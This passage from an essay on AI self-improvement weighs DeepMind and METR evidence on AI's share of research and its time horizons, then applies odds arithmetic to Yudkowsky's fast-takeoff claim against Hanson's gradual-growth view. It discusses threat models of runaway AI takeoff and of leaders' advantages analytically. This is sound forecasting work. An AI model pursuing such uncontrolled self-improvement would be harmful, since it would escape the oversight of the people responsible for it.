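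Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

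The two statements do not necessarily conflict. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady, and progress would still slow without it. But the October finding deserves more weight because it came from measurements, while the November remark came from an executive describing his company's success. The finding also makes it harder to generalize from the doubling at Anthropic to AI research as a whole.

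### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers give AI models tasks, mostly in software, and measure how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person a working day. This does not mean that the model takes eight hours or can do everything a person does in a day.

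*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation.

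We can't tell from this growth whether AI is improving itself, because developers have been adding compute and staff at exponential rates. Even a loop with r well below 1 can grow exponentially if its inputs do. The doubling time has shortened over the years, which could be due to a strengthening loop, better training methods or higher spending.

Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for self-improvement because a researcher has to decide what is worth trying before a computer has anything to check. Developers can train models on millions of programming problems with known answers, but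 they may wait months to learn whether a research direction was good.

### The verdict on speed

No AI has gone from ordinary ability to overwhelming power in weeks, but this hardly tests Yudkowsky's claim, which concerned systems above a threshold. Suppose someone who holds his view thinks there is a probability p that some AI has passed the threshold, and a probability q that an AI past it would have taken off by now. The absence of a takeoff then moves the odds towards a view on which no takeoff was expected by this factor:

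factor = 1 ÷ (1 − p × q)

With p at 0.1 and q at 0.9, the factor is only 1.1. With the same q, it would be 1.8 if p were 0.5 and 10 if p were 1. Each year in which AI gets better at research without taking off therefore counts for more than the year before.

It is hard to say how high p should be now. Yudkowsky's upper bound for the threshold is an AI that can write its own textbooks of AI theory. A 2026 model could probably revise such a textbook from published papers, but he meant an AI that understood minds well enough to redesign its own. Models that cannot yet design a useful evaluation don't clearly meet that standard. If his followers keep raising the standard as AI improves, the claim will become untestable.

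The gradual growth of AI's role in research is better evidence. In December 2008 Yudkowsky listed the paths that his analysis allowed (pp. 273–275), including one on which programmers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it still can't improve itself much. He thought this less likely than a self-improving cascade, and said it would count against him "to some degree". Progress so far looks a lot like that path. People have improved language models for years, and the models' contribution to research has grown from a minor convenience to perhaps a third of the pace of research at one company. If programmers go on to push an AI past the level of a very smart person and it still improves only smoothly, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about something central, because his analysis ruled that out.

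Gradual automation so far had a probability of perhaps 0.85 on Hanson's view and 0.6 on Yudkowsky's, which moves the odds towards Hanson by a factor of 1.4. But progress in AI research has also sped up at one leading company while the world economy has grown at its usual rate. This fits Yudkowsky's view better, because he expected the self-improvement loop to run first through the work of improving AI, whereas Hanson expected gains to build up through the whole economy. If this second outcome had a probability of 0.7 on Yudkowsky's view and 0.5 on Hanson's, it moves the odds back by the same factor.

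The question of speed remains undecided. Forecasters have struggled to predict even the near future. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and a group of people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. If METR's figure for Anthropic is right, a large part of such a speed-up happened within about a year, at least at that company.

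A fast loop would also make small leads much more important. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would represent as much progress as a 40-month lead does now. The follower's AI would be speeding up too, so the gap would keep growing only if the leader's loop was stronger or the follower could no longer copy the leader's results.
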